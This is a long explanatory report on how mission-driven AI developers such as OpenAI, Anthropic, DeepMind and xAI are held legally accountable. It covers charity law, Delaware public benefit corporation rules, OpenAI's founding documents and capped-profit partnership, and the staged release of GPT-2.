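# Accountability in mission-driven AI organisations that take on private capital and commercial deployment

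## Who answers to whom in a charity, an ordinary company and a public benefit corporation

Several of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems say they have a public purpose, usually called a mission. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit with the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that is generally smarter than people, benefits all of humanity. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a corporate charter that commits it to developing advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory of Google's parent company Alphabet, uses similar words on its website. Elon Musk's xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, started out in 2023 with a legal commitment to benefit society.

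Building such systems is expensive, and each of these organisations has taken money from private investors or a parent company that expects a return. In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, a report for the AI Now Institute, Lévesque (2026) compared Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and concluded that all three settle conflicts between mission and money in favour of money, whatever their legal form. Whether anyone could make them do otherwise depends on who holds legal power over their directors, which differs between a charity, an ordinary company and a public benefit corporation (PBC). A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside the stockholders' financial interests.

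### Four questions about a decision

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens's 2007 article about the European Union, defines accountability in a way that suits companies equally well. A decision-maker has to explain its conduct to a particular person or body, which can ask questions and pass judgment, and the decision-maker may face consequences. This is narrower than the everyday meaning, which can include anything from openness to good behaviour. Publishing information does not meet the definition, because nobody in particular has to scrutinise it. For Bovens, a penalty must be possible but need not be imposed, and it can take many forms, including a fine, a ruined career or a veto that blocks the decision.

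Under this definition, accountability for a decision at an AI company depends on who decides, who must receive information about the decision, who can object (by vote, veto or lawsuit), and who can impose a penalty (such as dismissal, damages or a court order).

The board of directors normally appoints the chief executive and has final authority over the company. Founders often sit on the board and may hold large blocks of votes. Investors supply capital in exchange for shares. Employees know most about what a model can do, and they can protest or leave, but their jobs give them no vote. Customers can take their business elsewhere. State attorneys general, the chief legal officers of the US states, enforce charity law, among other duties. *Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest* (Schuett, 2021) summarises a survey that identified nine types of actors, inside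 and outside the company, who can improve how it governs AI, and found that they often achieve most in combination.

A share normally carries both control rights (the power to vote or appoint directors) and economic rights (a claim on the profits). AI companies have separated the two, so knowing who owns one reveals little about who runs it. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI's commercial company but appoints all of its directors, while at Anthropic a trust whose members have no financial stake can appoint four of the seven directors.

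### A charity

A US charity has no owners. It can pay salaries and charge for services, but a charitable corporation in California may not distribute money the way a company pays dividends, as the state's chief justice, Guerrero, explained in *Turner v. Victoria* (2023). A charity's directors owe a fiduciary duty, the legal duty to act with care and loyalty, to the charity and its purpose.

In a private trust, the named beneficiaries enforce that duty by watching the trustees and going to court if something goes wrong. A charity usually has no identifiable beneficiary who could do this, because it serves the public or some broad part of it. English common law gave the job to the attorney general, the Crown's senior lawyer, and the American states adopted the arrangement. The ALI Adviser, a publication of the American Law Institute, sets out the modern version from a draft of the institute's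 restatement of charity law. A state attorney general can investigate, obtain documents, issue subpoenas and ask a court to protect charitable assets, and must receive notice of any court case that affects those assets. The attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and in OpenAI's case the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies them as "all of humanity".

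An attorney general cannot run the charity, however. The same draft restatement bars the office from replacing the directors' judgment with its own on matters within their discretion, such as operational decisions, and the office has to go to court for a binding ruling. It may also have many charities to watch. The California Attorney General (2022) reported supervising well over 100,000. In *Donor Standing to Enforce Charitable Gifts* (2005), Goodwin thought it virtually impossible for these offices to monitor how each charity spends gifts that donors have restricted to a particular use. A spokesman for Delaware's attorney general told The Philadelphia Inquirer in 2025 that the state rarely intervenes over a nonprofit's corporate charter (*How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company*).

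Standing, the legal right to bring a particular claim to court, is limited for everyone except the attorney general, though California's rules are fairly broad. Section 12598 of the California Government Code gives the attorney general primary responsibility for supervising charities, but section 5142 of the California Corporations Code lets several others sue over a breach of charitable trust, which is roughly the use of a charity's assets against its purpose. These include the charity itself, its officers and directors, people with a contractual or property interest in the assets, and anyone to whom the attorney general grants "relator status", a permission to bring the case on the state's behalf.

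Directors are the most useful of the people who can sue over a charity's mismanagement, because they see what the board does. Until *Turner v. Victoria*, it was uncertain whether they could continue a suit after losing their seat. Debra Turner, one of five directors of a charitable foundation, had sued the other four over a $15 million settlement with the founder's disinherited son. The four then declined to re-elect her and argued that a former director could no longer pursue the case. In August 2023 the California Supreme Court ruled that she could. It reasoned that otherwise directors accused of wrongdoing could end a lawsuit by removing the person who had brought it, leaving enforcement to an attorney general who cannot handle it alone.

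At common law, donors cannot enforce the terms of a completed gift unless they expressly kept an interest in it. Connecticut's highest court held this in a 1997 ruling quoted in Church Law & Tax's *A Connecticut court issues an important ruling*. *Donor Standing to Enforce Charitable Gifts in the 21st Century* (McLaughlin, 2025) found that the trend favours letting donors sue, but that the law has become so inconsistent that the outcome can depend on arbitrary details. States that allow such suits have not had large numbers of vexatious ones.

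The people a charity exists to help generally have no standing to sue, according to CALI's *Supervision/Enforcement of Charitable Trusts*, a law textbook chapter. New York makes an exception for beneficiaries with a "special interest", which was at issue in a case between an Israeli college and the charity Hadassah, available on FindLaw. If a charity's beneficiary is humanity, it is hard to see who would have such an interest.

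### An ordinary Delaware company

An ordinary Delaware company, unlike a charity, has owners, and they hold most of the power to challenge how it is run. Stockholders elect the directors and can vote them out or sell their shares to someone who will. The directors owe duties of care and loyalty to the company and its stockholders, and Delaware courts have held that directors of a for-profit company may not sacrifice the stockholders' interests to pursue another purpose. Within that limit, courts apply the business judgment rule. They presume that a decision was proper if the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and had no personal stake in it, even if it lost the company a lot of money.

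A stockholder who believes the directors have injured the company can bring a derivative suit on the company's behalf, and any damages go to the company. Delaware sets no minimum holding for these suits, according to Open Casebook, so one share is enough. The stockholder must usually ask the board to act first or show that asking would be futile.

Employees, customers and members of the public can sue a company for wrongs done to them, such as an injury or a broken contract, but not for departing from its mission. Alphabet is a conventional for-profit corporation, so a statement such as Google DeepMind's promise to "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity" creates no duty that an outsider can enforce unless it misleads investors or consumers.

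### A Delaware public benefit corporation

Delaware created the public benefit corporation (PBC) on 1 August 2013, according to *Public Benefit Corporations (DE)* (Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo, 2020). Section 362 of the state's General Corporation Law, in the Delaware Code subchapter *Public Benefit Corporations*, defines a PBC as a for-profit corporation that intends to produce a public benefit and "to operate in a responsible and sustainable manner". The company must name one or more specific public benefits in its certificate of incorporation, its founding document. A benefit can be scientific, medical, educational or of many other kinds, and can consist of reducing a harm.

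Under the balancing duty in sections 362(a) and 365(a), the board must manage the company in a way that balances its stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of the people its conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in its certificate. The statute does not weight or rank the three.

How much this protects the mission depends on section 365(b), which says that a director owes no duty to people on the ground that they have an interest in the public benefit or are affected by the company. When a director has to strike the balance, the director satisfies the fiduciary duties to the company and its stockholders if the decision is informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". A court applying this test examines whether the directors studied the matter, whether they had a conflict of interest and whether the result was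 beyond all reason, but not whether they struck the right balance.

Under section 365(c), owning the company's stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest in a balancing decision, unless it would do so in an ordinary company. A director whose shares will rise when a model goes on sale can therefore still count as disinterested. If a director has no conflict, a failure to balance is neither bad faith nor disloyalty for the purposes of the two sections that let a company excuse its directors from damages and cover their legal costs. Unless the certificate of incorporation sets a stricter rule, such a director is unlikely to pay anything.

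Section 366 requires the company to give its stockholders a statement, at least once every two years, on how it has promoted the public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The statement must cover the board's objectives, the standards the board has adopted for measuring progress, factual results under those standards, and an assessment of success. The board therefore assesses the company against standards it chose itself. The company does not have to publish the statement unless its certificate or bylaws require it. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker in an interview about OpenAI that it is very hard to know how well a company is governed when so little has to be public.

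Section 367 limits who can sue to enforce the balancing duty. Plaintiffs must own, alone or together, at least 2% of the company's outstanding shares on the day they file. For a company listed on a national securities exchange, the threshold is the lesser of 2% of outstanding shares and shares with a market value of $2 million.

The gap between those two thresholds is enormous for a large AI developer. *The Philadelphia Inquirer* put OpenAI's value at about $500 billion in late 2025. If all shares are worth the same, 2% of an unlisted company that size is $10 billion, which only a handful of investors could muster. If the company were listed, $2 million would be enough. The 2% threshold is the lower one only for listed companies worth less than $100 million. A stock-market listing exposes a company to more pressure for profit, but it also lets far more stockholders sue over the mission, including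 those who think the board cares too much about it.

The intended beneficiaries of a PBC cannot sue under these rules, because directors owe them no duty and they could not bring the case without shares anyway. There is a reasonable argument for excluding them. If everyone could sue over every model release, competitors and campaigners with opposite demands could tie up any decision. A board with a duty to everybody could also justify almost any choice by pointing to somebody's interest. Charity law handles the same problem by giving the claim to the attorney general, but Delaware's PBC law gives it to no public official.

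A company can agree to more than the statute requires. In 2025, for example, OpenAI agreed to conditions with Delaware's attorney general that require the directors of its PBC to consider only the mission when they decide safety and security questions.

### One warning, two boards

Suppose a developer has finished a model that it expects to be very profitable, but its safety staff report that the model gives dangerous help with cyberattacks. After reading the same report, one board might delay the release by six months, losing $1 billion in sales, while another might release the model on schedule.

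If the developer is a charity, the delay is almost impossible to challenge. No owner has a claim to the lost billion. A donor who wanted a faster launch would ordinarily lack standing to sue, and an attorney general has no grounds to overrule an operational judgment that fits the charity's purpose. The release is easier to challenge. The attorney general could demand the safety report and the board's minutes, and ask a court to find that the directors had put revenue ahead of the charity's purpose. In California, a director who had voted against the release could also sue, and could continue the case even if the other directors then removed them from the board. Either plaintiff would still have to prove a breach of duty. The board might well win if it had a reasoned case for the release, for instance that the people who defend computer networks urgently needed the model.

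In an ordinary Delaware company, the holder of a single share could sue over either decision. A suit over the delay would probably fail if the directors had acted to protect the company from lawsuits, regulators and a loss of trust. It would be more likely to succeed if they had announced that they were giving up the stockholders' money for the good of the world. Angry investors would be more likely to replace the board than to sue. Stockholders suing over the release would have to show that it had injured the company. Under a doctrine named after the 1996 *Caremark* case, Delaware directors can be liable for consciously ignoring signs that their company is breaking the law, but these claims seldom succeed, and a model can be dangerous without being illegal. Victims of a cyberattack could try to recover their own losses, but no one could sue on the ground that the release was bad for humanity.

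A PBC helps a cautious board because its directors can say openly that they put safety ahead of profit. An objecting stockholder would need 2% of the shares, or $2 million worth in a listed company, to sue. The directors could then rely on section 365(b), which protects a decision that is informed, disinterested and one that a person of sound judgment could approve. But the board that released the model can meet the same test. It had read the report, its members' shares do not in themselves make them interested, and plenty of people of sound judgment would release a useful product with a known risk. Since the statute protects directors whether they favour safety or profit, the outcome depends on what the directors want and on who can replace them. In a PBC with no added safeguards, the stockholders hold that power.

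### How xAI gave up its public benefit

Stockholders can also vote to end a company's PBC status. Delaware used to require the approval of two-thirds of the outstanding shares for a company to become a PBC or to stop being one. In 2020 the legislature lowered the threshold to a majority (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2020), which made the form easier to adopt and to leave. The same amendments, in force from 16 July 2020, abolished the appraisal rights of stockholders who opposed the change, which had let them demand a cash payment for their shares at a value set by a court (Potter Anderson, *Delaware Makes it Easier for Corporations to Become Public Benefit Corporations*, 2020).

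xAI left under Nevada law, which is tougher. Nevada's business register, in SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023), dates the company's formation to 9 March 2023. It was a benefit corporation, Nevada's equivalent of a PBC, and The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure* quoted its purpose as a "material positive impact on society and the environment". The Nevada Revised Statutes' *Benefit Corporations* chapter requires such a company to report every year, to post the report on its public website if it has one, and to state whether, in the board's opinion, it failed in any material respect to pursue its public benefit. The Decoder understood this as an assessment by an outsider. The statute is weaker than that: the company must apply a third party's standard, but it can do the assessing itself and needs no audit. A single director can sue to enforce the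 benefit, as can a stockholder with 2% of a class of shares. The intended beneficiaries have no claim in Nevada either.

A Nevada company can end its benefit corporation status only with the approval of two-thirds of the votes in every class of shares, including classes that otherwise have no vote. Nevada's chapter on benefit corporations does not require the company to consult a regulator or announce the change to the public. xAI had ended its status by 9 May 2024. If its financial year was the calendar year, its first annual benefit report was due at the end of April 2024.

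More than a year passed before the change became widely known. In May 2025, Fortune (2025) still named xAI alongside Anthropic as an AI company that had chosen to be a public benefit corporation. CNBC broke the news from Nevada state records in August 2025. By then, directors and stockholders no longer had any benefit duty to enforce. The company has since merged with Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, and in July 2026 it took the name SpaceXAI (Moon, 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*).

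A charity has no investors who could vote to abandon its purpose, and an attorney general can go to court to keep its assets in charitable use. When OpenAI's nonprofit set out to change the company's structure, the Delaware attorney general's review alone lasted from October 2024 to October 2025.

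## Founding promises at DeepMind and OpenAI, 2014 to 2018

Demis Hassabis founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Mustafa Suleyman and Shane Legg, whom he had met at a lecture on AI safety. The company had no charitable status to protect its purpose, so the founders tried to do so through the terms of its sale to Google on 26 January 2014. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby described two of those terms in the Executive Functions interview *The Many Challenges of AI Safety*. Google would not use DeepMind's AI for military purposes, and an ethics committee separate from Google's corporate leadership would oversee the technology.

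### DeepMind's ethics board

Outsiders learned almost nothing about how the committee worked. The Guardian asked DeepMind and Google for information several times, but DeepMind refused to name the members, describe their discussions or confirm that they had formally met. The newspaper got its only on-the-record answer in January 2016, at a press conference about DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo, when Hassabis replied, "We have convened our ethics board", and described it as internal.

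In 2017 DeepMind added a second, public ethics group. Suleyman said at the time that the secret board concentrated on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a problem with a horizon of 10 to 30 years, according to Quartz's *DeepMind now has two ethics groups*. Other groups covered DeepMind's current work. The company had set up an independent panel of nine experts in February 2016, for example, for its projects with Britain's National Health Service.

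The secret board may have done careful work, but neither company disclosed whether it could question managers and impose some consequence on them, as accountability in Bovens's sense requires. Secrecy also made the promise easy to break, because no outsider would notice if the board stopped meeting or filled up with Google's own managers. The founders would notice, but they now worked for Google, and unless the sale contract gave them a right to sue, they could only complain or resign.

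### DeepMind's bid for independence

The 2014 terms apparently did not produce the oversight Hassabis thought he had obtained. By Mallaby's account, from 2016 to 2019 he ran a secret campaign, called Project Mario, to make Google's leaders accept an independent safety board.

DeepMind's leaders also negotiated over its legal form. Their proposals included a partial spinout and a legal structure used by nonprofits, according to Singh (2021) in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, which draws on a Wall Street Journal story. The Verge Today, citing the same story, reported that the founders argued a single company should not control such powerful AI. Google rejected the idea. In late April 2021, DeepMind told its staff that the years-long talks were over. According to Singh, an ethics board consisting mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead.

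Google's refusal is easy to understand, since it owned DeepMind, paid for its large losses and wanted to make money from its research. In 2014 the founders could have refused to sell, but by 2021 the strongest threat they had left was to quit. A board of executives has one advantage over a panel of outside advisers, because executives can usually cancel a project. But they answer to Alphabet's management, and the 2014 committee was supposed to be separate from Google's leadership. A seller who wants an acquirer's promise to last needs to give someone outside the acquirer the power to enforce it, such as a veto or a right to sue.

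### OpenAI's certificate and tax application

Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI in December 2015. Musk later testified that they intended it as a "counterpoint" to DeepMind, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. In February 2016 he emailed Altman and Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". The email appears in his legal complaint, reproduced in HackerNoon's *Musk Says He Did All the Heavy Lifting in OpenAI's Early Years*.

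As a charity, OpenAI had no shares, so no company could take it over by buying them. Its certificate of incorporation, dated 8 December 2015, is attached to the *Initial Registration Form* (2017) that OpenAI filed with California's attorney general. The specific purpose given in the certificate was to fund "research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial intelligence". The resulting technology would benefit the public, and OpenAI "will seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable", meaning that it would try to release it for anyone to use and modify. The certificate did not mention safety, AGI or humanity.

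The promise about money was much firmer than the one about openness. The certificate "irrevocably dedicated" OpenAI's property to its charitable purposes and barred any part of its income or assets from benefiting a director, an officer or any other private person. If OpenAI closed, any assets left after paying its debts would go to another tax-exempt charity or to a government for a public purpose. An attorney general could ask a court to enforce these terms. But the charity could still own a for-profit company, as long as the charity's own assets stayed in charitable use. The promise of open-source technology would have been harder to enforce, because "will seek" and "when applicable" left nearly everything to the directors' discretion.

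OpenAI's bylaws allowed for between one and seven directors. The directors were the corporation's only members, so no one outside the board had a vote. The members elected the directors and could remove them with or without cause. They also voted on changes to the certificate of incorporation and on any sale of substantially all the assets. A donor who wanted a vote therefore needed a board seat, and Musk and Altman both had one.

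OpenAI also registered about eighteen months late with the California attorney general, who supervised it. California requires a charity to register within thirty days of receiving assets. OpenAI received its first assets on 7 January 2016, and the attorney general's office received its registration form on 28 August 2017.

OpenAI stated its broader mission in the application for tax exemption it submitted to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) on 1 September 2016. It said it aimed to develop digital intelligence in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole", without needing to generate a financial return. OpenAI also told the IRS that it did not plan to enter joint ventures with for-profit organisations or play any role in developing commercial products, according to AP's *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*. The IRS granted the exemption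 on 3 November 2016.

The IRS can withdraw a charity's tax exemption, but a charity may change its plans, and OpenAI's 2016 statement of what it did not plan to do gave the public no right to stop it from doing those things later. OpenAI also changed the mission statement in its tax filings. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, found that by 2024 it was a single sentence about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and no longer mentioned safety or freedom from the need for financial returns.

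### Pledges and gifts

At its launch OpenAI announced that its donors had "committed $1 billion". OpenAI (2025) stated in a court filing that its tax filings show about $133.2 million in charitable contributions from 2016 to 2020, roughly 13% of the sum announced. Only OpenAI could have demanded the rest, and only if the pledges were legally binding. Its co-chairs were Altman and Musk, and Musk was the donor who had promised the most. According to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*, OpenAI said at its launch that he would eventually give as much as $1 billion.

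Sources disagree about how much Musk gave OpenAI. He testified that he contributed $38 million "in monetary terms", a figure reported in TechYes' *I did say that i would commit up to a billion dollars*. His complaint says he gave more than $44 million up to September 2020, made up of over $15 million in 2016, nearly $20 million in 2017 and further support after that. It also says he leased OpenAI's San Francisco office and paid its monthly overheads. The larger figure probably includes rent and running costs that the smaller one leaves out, which would explain the gap of about $6 million. Musk claimed on social media in 2023 that he had given roughly $100 million, but said in his deposition that this was a mistake.

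Musk supplied around three-tenths of what OpenAI received in those five years, on either of the first two figures. Because he could stop paying, he had influence that was not in the bylaws. He made his last quarterly gift of $5 million in May 2017 but kept paying the rent until 2020. According to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), Altman testified that Musk had "not come through on his promises" and had put the company in a very difficult place.

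### The 2017 dispute over control

During 2017 the founders began to worry that AGI would "ultimately require large amounts of capital", more than they could raise from donors, according to a court order available on FindLaw. They began to discuss a for-profit company, and had to agree on how to divide its voting shares, because whoever holds most of them chooses the board. They had not faced this question with the charity, which had no shares and gave a large donor on the board one vote, like every other director.

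On 15 September 2017 Musk registered a public benefit corporation, Open Artificial Technologies, as OpenAI's proposed new structure. OpenAI published the registration years later and wrote that Musk had walked away when he failed to get majority equity and full control. The registration is strong evidence that Musk was willing to give up the purely nonprofit form. OpenAI's account of his demands deserves more caution, because he was suing OpenAI at the time. If that account is right, public benefit status would have done little to restrain him as majority stockholder.

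Altman testified that OpenAI was founded partly out of the belief that no one person should control AGI, however good their intentions. But he was not neutral, since he and Musk had both wanted to be chief executive.

Other records from 2017 are awkward for Musk's opponents. That September Shivon Zilis, an associate of Musk, emailed him that Brockman wanted to continue with the nonprofit structure. Two months later Brockman wrote in a private note that they could not say they were committed to it, because if they soon switched to a for-profit form "then it was a lie". According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*, a judge cited both documents when she allowed Musk's fraud claims to go to trial. The note suggests that Brockman understood how much an assurance about the nonprofit would matter to the person receiving it, though a note written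 during a negotiation does not prove a settled plan.

All this happened in private. The public, in whose name the founders were negotiating, learned the details through Musk's lawsuit, which began in 2024.

OpenAI's filing also refers to a combination with Tesla, Musk's car company, that did not take place. Musk resigned from the board effective 21 February 2018. Under the bylaws, his membership ended at the same time, and he lost his vote on who ran OpenAI and on any change to its purpose. He also lost a director's right to sue over the charity's management. The later ruling in *Turner v. Victoria* did not help him, because he had not filed a case before he left.

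When Musk sued, he had to base his case mainly on his gifts, which had reached OpenAI indirectly. Before OpenAI had its tax exemption, his money went through YC, a charity that acted as its sponsor. Afterwards it went through donor-advised funds, accounts at a charity that takes legal ownership of the money and lets the donor recommend where it goes. OpenAI argued that Musk had therefore given up any right to enforce conditions on the money. In January 2026 the judge ruled that using an intermediary did not deprive him of standing, but he lost the case that May because he had sued too late.

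### The 2018 Charter

In 2018, after Musk's departure, OpenAI published its Charter, a one-page list of principles for pursuing its mission. The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It was not part of the certificate of incorporation and named no one to check whether OpenAI followed it.

The best-known sentence in OpenAI's Charter is "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." OpenAI also promised to use any influence over AGI's deployment for the benefit of all, and to avoid uses that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". Humanity cannot sue, so enforcement falls to the attorneys general, who would start from the purpose in the certificate of incorporation. In 2018 that purpose was still the narrower one of funding technology, so a court would have applied a less ambitious commitment than the Charter's. In the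 California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025), OpenAI accepted that the nonprofit's directors owe fiduciary duties to the mission and to its public beneficiaries. This brings the law closer to the Charter and gives the state a stronger basis for a case, but it does not let members of the public bring one.

OpenAI expected to need "substantial resources" and promised to minimise conflicts of interest among employees and stakeholders that could compromise broad benefit. Its bylaws partly supported this promise with rules on transactions in which a director or officer had a personal interest. No outsider had the power to decide that an investor had gained too much influence.

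The most unusual commitment is that OpenAI will stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" and start assisting it if that project comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", with the details left to case-by-case agreements. OpenAI decides whether a rival shares its values and takes safety seriously, and how close it is to AGI. A rival that thought it qualified would have no contract to sue on until it signed such an agreement. An attorney general could ask whether the directors had considered the question honestly, but a court would be reluctant to replace their forecast of a competitor's progress with its own.

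There is a case for letting the directors decide when the assistance clause applies, since a rigid rule could force OpenAI to help a reckless competitor that had merely described itself as safe. But the Charter's next principle holds that OpenAI must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because advocacy alone would be insufficient. A board that did not want to stop competing could easily cite this principle to argue that staying ahead served the mission. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* later listed the assistance clause beside the cap on investors' returns and the nonprofit's power to override commercial interests, as parts of a structure meant to align the company's incentives. The cap and the override had legal force, while the assistance clause depended on the board's willingness to act on it.

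Employees may have been the Charter's most effective enforcers, since they could point to a published promise and threaten to leave if the company ignored it. The 2025 agreement with California gave the Charter some legal weight by requiring OpenAI's public benefit corporation to publish it, describing it as the principles the company "will use to execute the Mission". Not For Private Gain's *November Update*, by critics of the restructuring, counted the stop-and-assist commitment among the terms that survived. California could clearly object if OpenAI took the Charter down, but it is less clear that the state could make OpenAI stop competing, because the explicit obligation is to publish.

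In April 2026 Altman published a new set of principles, which heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) described as more personal and more political than the Charter. According to index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*, the new principles omit the Charter's promise to step aside for a safer project. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website that August.

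In 2017 OpenAI told California that it wanted to "openly share its plans and capabilities along the way". A year later, its Charter said that it published most of its research but expected safety and security concerns to reduce this, while sharing safety, policy and standards research would become more important. This forecast did not oblige OpenAI to publish anything in particular, so nobody could enforce it. There are good reasons to withhold some research, such as a method that would help attackers. But OpenAI could also cite safety and security when withholding research for commercial advantage, and it gave outsiders no way to check which reason applied.

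OpenAI's certificate still contained the older promise to seek to open-source technology. An amendment filed in April 2020 replaced it with a promise to "seek to distribute" the technology for the public benefit when applicable, and made ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity the corporation's specific purpose. Under the bylaws attached to the 2017 registration, the directors were the only members who could vote on such an amendment.

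## OpenAI takes investors, withholds a model and starts selling access, 2019 to 2022

In February 2019 OpenAI declined to publish a language model that it thought people could misuse. The next month its directors set up a for-profit company under the charity and opened it to investors. By September 2020 OpenAI was selling access to a much larger model and had licensed that model to Microsoft. The directors had final authority over each of these changes. Until Microsoft invested in July 2019 and acquired a veto over some decisions, hardly anyone outside the board except the attorneys general could challenge them.

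### The capped-profit company

The new company, OpenAI LP, was a limited partnership. The nonprofit was the general partner, which gave its board control of the business, and investors and employees were limited partners with a financial interest in it (OpenAI, 2019). Most of OpenAI's staff, around 100 people, now worked for the partnership, which could offer them a stake similar to shares in a start-up.

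Each limited partner agreed to a cap on its returns. The first investors included the venture capital firm Khosla Ventures and the charitable foundation of LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman. Their cap was 100 times the money they put in. OpenAI expected to give later investors a lower multiple, and any returns above the caps belonged to the nonprofit.

In a simplified example, a partnership has a single investor, who puts in $10 million. The investor receives all payouts up to a cap of 100 times that amount, or $1 billion, and the nonprofit receives the rest.

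| Total paid out | Investor receives | Multiple of investment | Nonprofit receives | Nonprofit's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $10 million | 1 | $0 | 0% |
| $100 million | $100 million | 10 | $0 | 0% |
| $1 billion | $1 billion | 100 | $0 | 0% |
| $2 billion | $1 billion | 100 | $1 billion | 50% |
| $10 billion | $1 billion | 100 | $9 billion | 90% |
| $100 billion | $1 billion | 100 | $99 billion | 99% |

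When many investors share the payouts, the company has to pay out far more before any of them reaches a cap. If $10 million bought 1% of all payouts, the partnership would have to pay out $100 billion before that investor reached the $1 billion cap. Most venture capitalists would be delighted with ten times their money. At that return, a capped investor receives as much as an uncapped one and has the same reasons to press for more revenue.

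Before Microsoft invested, its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, wrote in a July 2019 email that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies and that she was "not sure it is terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". GeekWire found the email among the exhibits in Elon Musk's lawsuit.

OpenAI expected AGI to be worth vastly more than the capped returns it would owe its investors. Greg Brockman wrote that in this case "all but a fraction is returned to the world", according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*. Obsolete used an economist's estimates of the value of AGI to put OpenAI's possible worth at $30.9 trillion, of which Microsoft's capped share would be less than 1%. A cap that has no effect on an ordinary success could still serve to share out a fortune of that size, but it did little to relieve commercial pressure in the years before such a fortune existed.

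Later caps were lower multiples of the amount invested, but they still allowed very large payouts. Documents seen by Fortune (2023) allowed Microsoft to receive up to $92 billion on a total investment of $13 billion, or about seven times its investment. At that multiple, the investor with $10 million could receive at most about $71 million. Venture capitalists who were then buying employees' shares could receive up to $150 billion.

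The same documents set out the order of payment as of January 2023. "First close partners", whom Fortune could not identify with certainty, would recover their investment first. Microsoft would then take 75% of profits until it had recovered its $13 billion, which would require about $17.3 billion of profit. The nonprofit was entitled only to profits above the investors' caps. OpenAI was projecting a loss of more than $508 million for 2022, so the nonprofit could expect to wait a long time for its share.

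The caps could also change. Irpan (2020) asked in *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing* what would prevent a cap of 100 times from later becoming 1,000 times. No outsider had the power to prevent it. According to a footnote in a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board, which GeekWire reported from the 2026 trial, Microsoft's $92 billion cap would grow by 20% a year from 2025, enough to double in about four years. OpenAI removed the caps in its 2025 restructuring.

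### The mission clause and the voting rule

Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the partnership's duty to OpenAI's Charter came first, even if this cost them their entire stake. The paperwork opened with a large purple box, which included a warning, quoted in Obsolete, that it might be hard to know "what role money will play in a post-AGI world".

The agreement went further than public benefit corporation law, which does not rank mission above profit. An investor who had signed it would have struggled to sue OpenAI for being too cautious. But it gave nobody a new way to object if OpenAI was not cautious enough, which was still up to the directors and the attorneys general.

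OpenAI also allowed only a minority of directors to hold a financial stake in the partnership at any one time, and those with a stake could not vote on decisions where the limited partners' interests might conflict with the mission, such as payouts. The board had eight members in March 2019, so at most three could hold a stake. Sam Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever worked for the company, and the five outside directors were Hoffman, Adam D'Angelo, Holden Karnofsky, Tasha McCauley and Shivon Zilis.

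The voting rule works only if someone recognises the conflict. Conflicts over payouts are easy to recognise, but releasing a product or signing a licence can also make a stake more valuable. OpenAI named nobody outside the board to decide when the rule applied. It also did not explain in its announcement whether a stake held by a director's foundation, such as Hoffman's, would count.

Microsoft knew a year before the public that OpenAI was planning a commercial arm. In March 2018 Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wondered in an email whether "the big OpenAI donors are aware of these plans". He could not imagine that they had funded an open effort so that OpenAI could build "a closed, for profit thing on its back". The donors had no vote, whether or not they knew of the plans.

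The attorneys general of Delaware and California could have asked a court to intervene, but to win they would have had to show that the terms put the charity's assets to private use. Musk's 2026 trial left the issue open because the jury decided the case on the timing of his lawsuit and never considered whether OpenAI had broken its charitable trust, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026).

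### GPT-2, released in four stages

On 14 February 2019, less than four weeks before it announced the partnership, OpenAI presented GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Given a short prompt, it could produce a page or more of coherent prose, although it sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water.

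OpenAI published a much smaller version of the model and a technical paper, but withheld the full model, the training code and the data. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that people might use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. It also cited the forecast in OpenAI's Charter that safety concerns would reduce its publishing. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted that it was not sure it was right. Because other researchers could reproduce the model, as OpenAI acknowledged, withholding it could at most gain time.

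OpenAI made the decision itself, though it sought advice on how to present it. In the announcement, OpenAI thanks two directors, Brockman and McCauley, for comments on drafts, so at least part of the board knew of the plan before the public did. It also thanks several outside scholars, who had no vote on the decision.

In May OpenAI turned its decision to withhold the model into what it called a staged release, publishing progressively larger versions over several months. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) documented the whole process.

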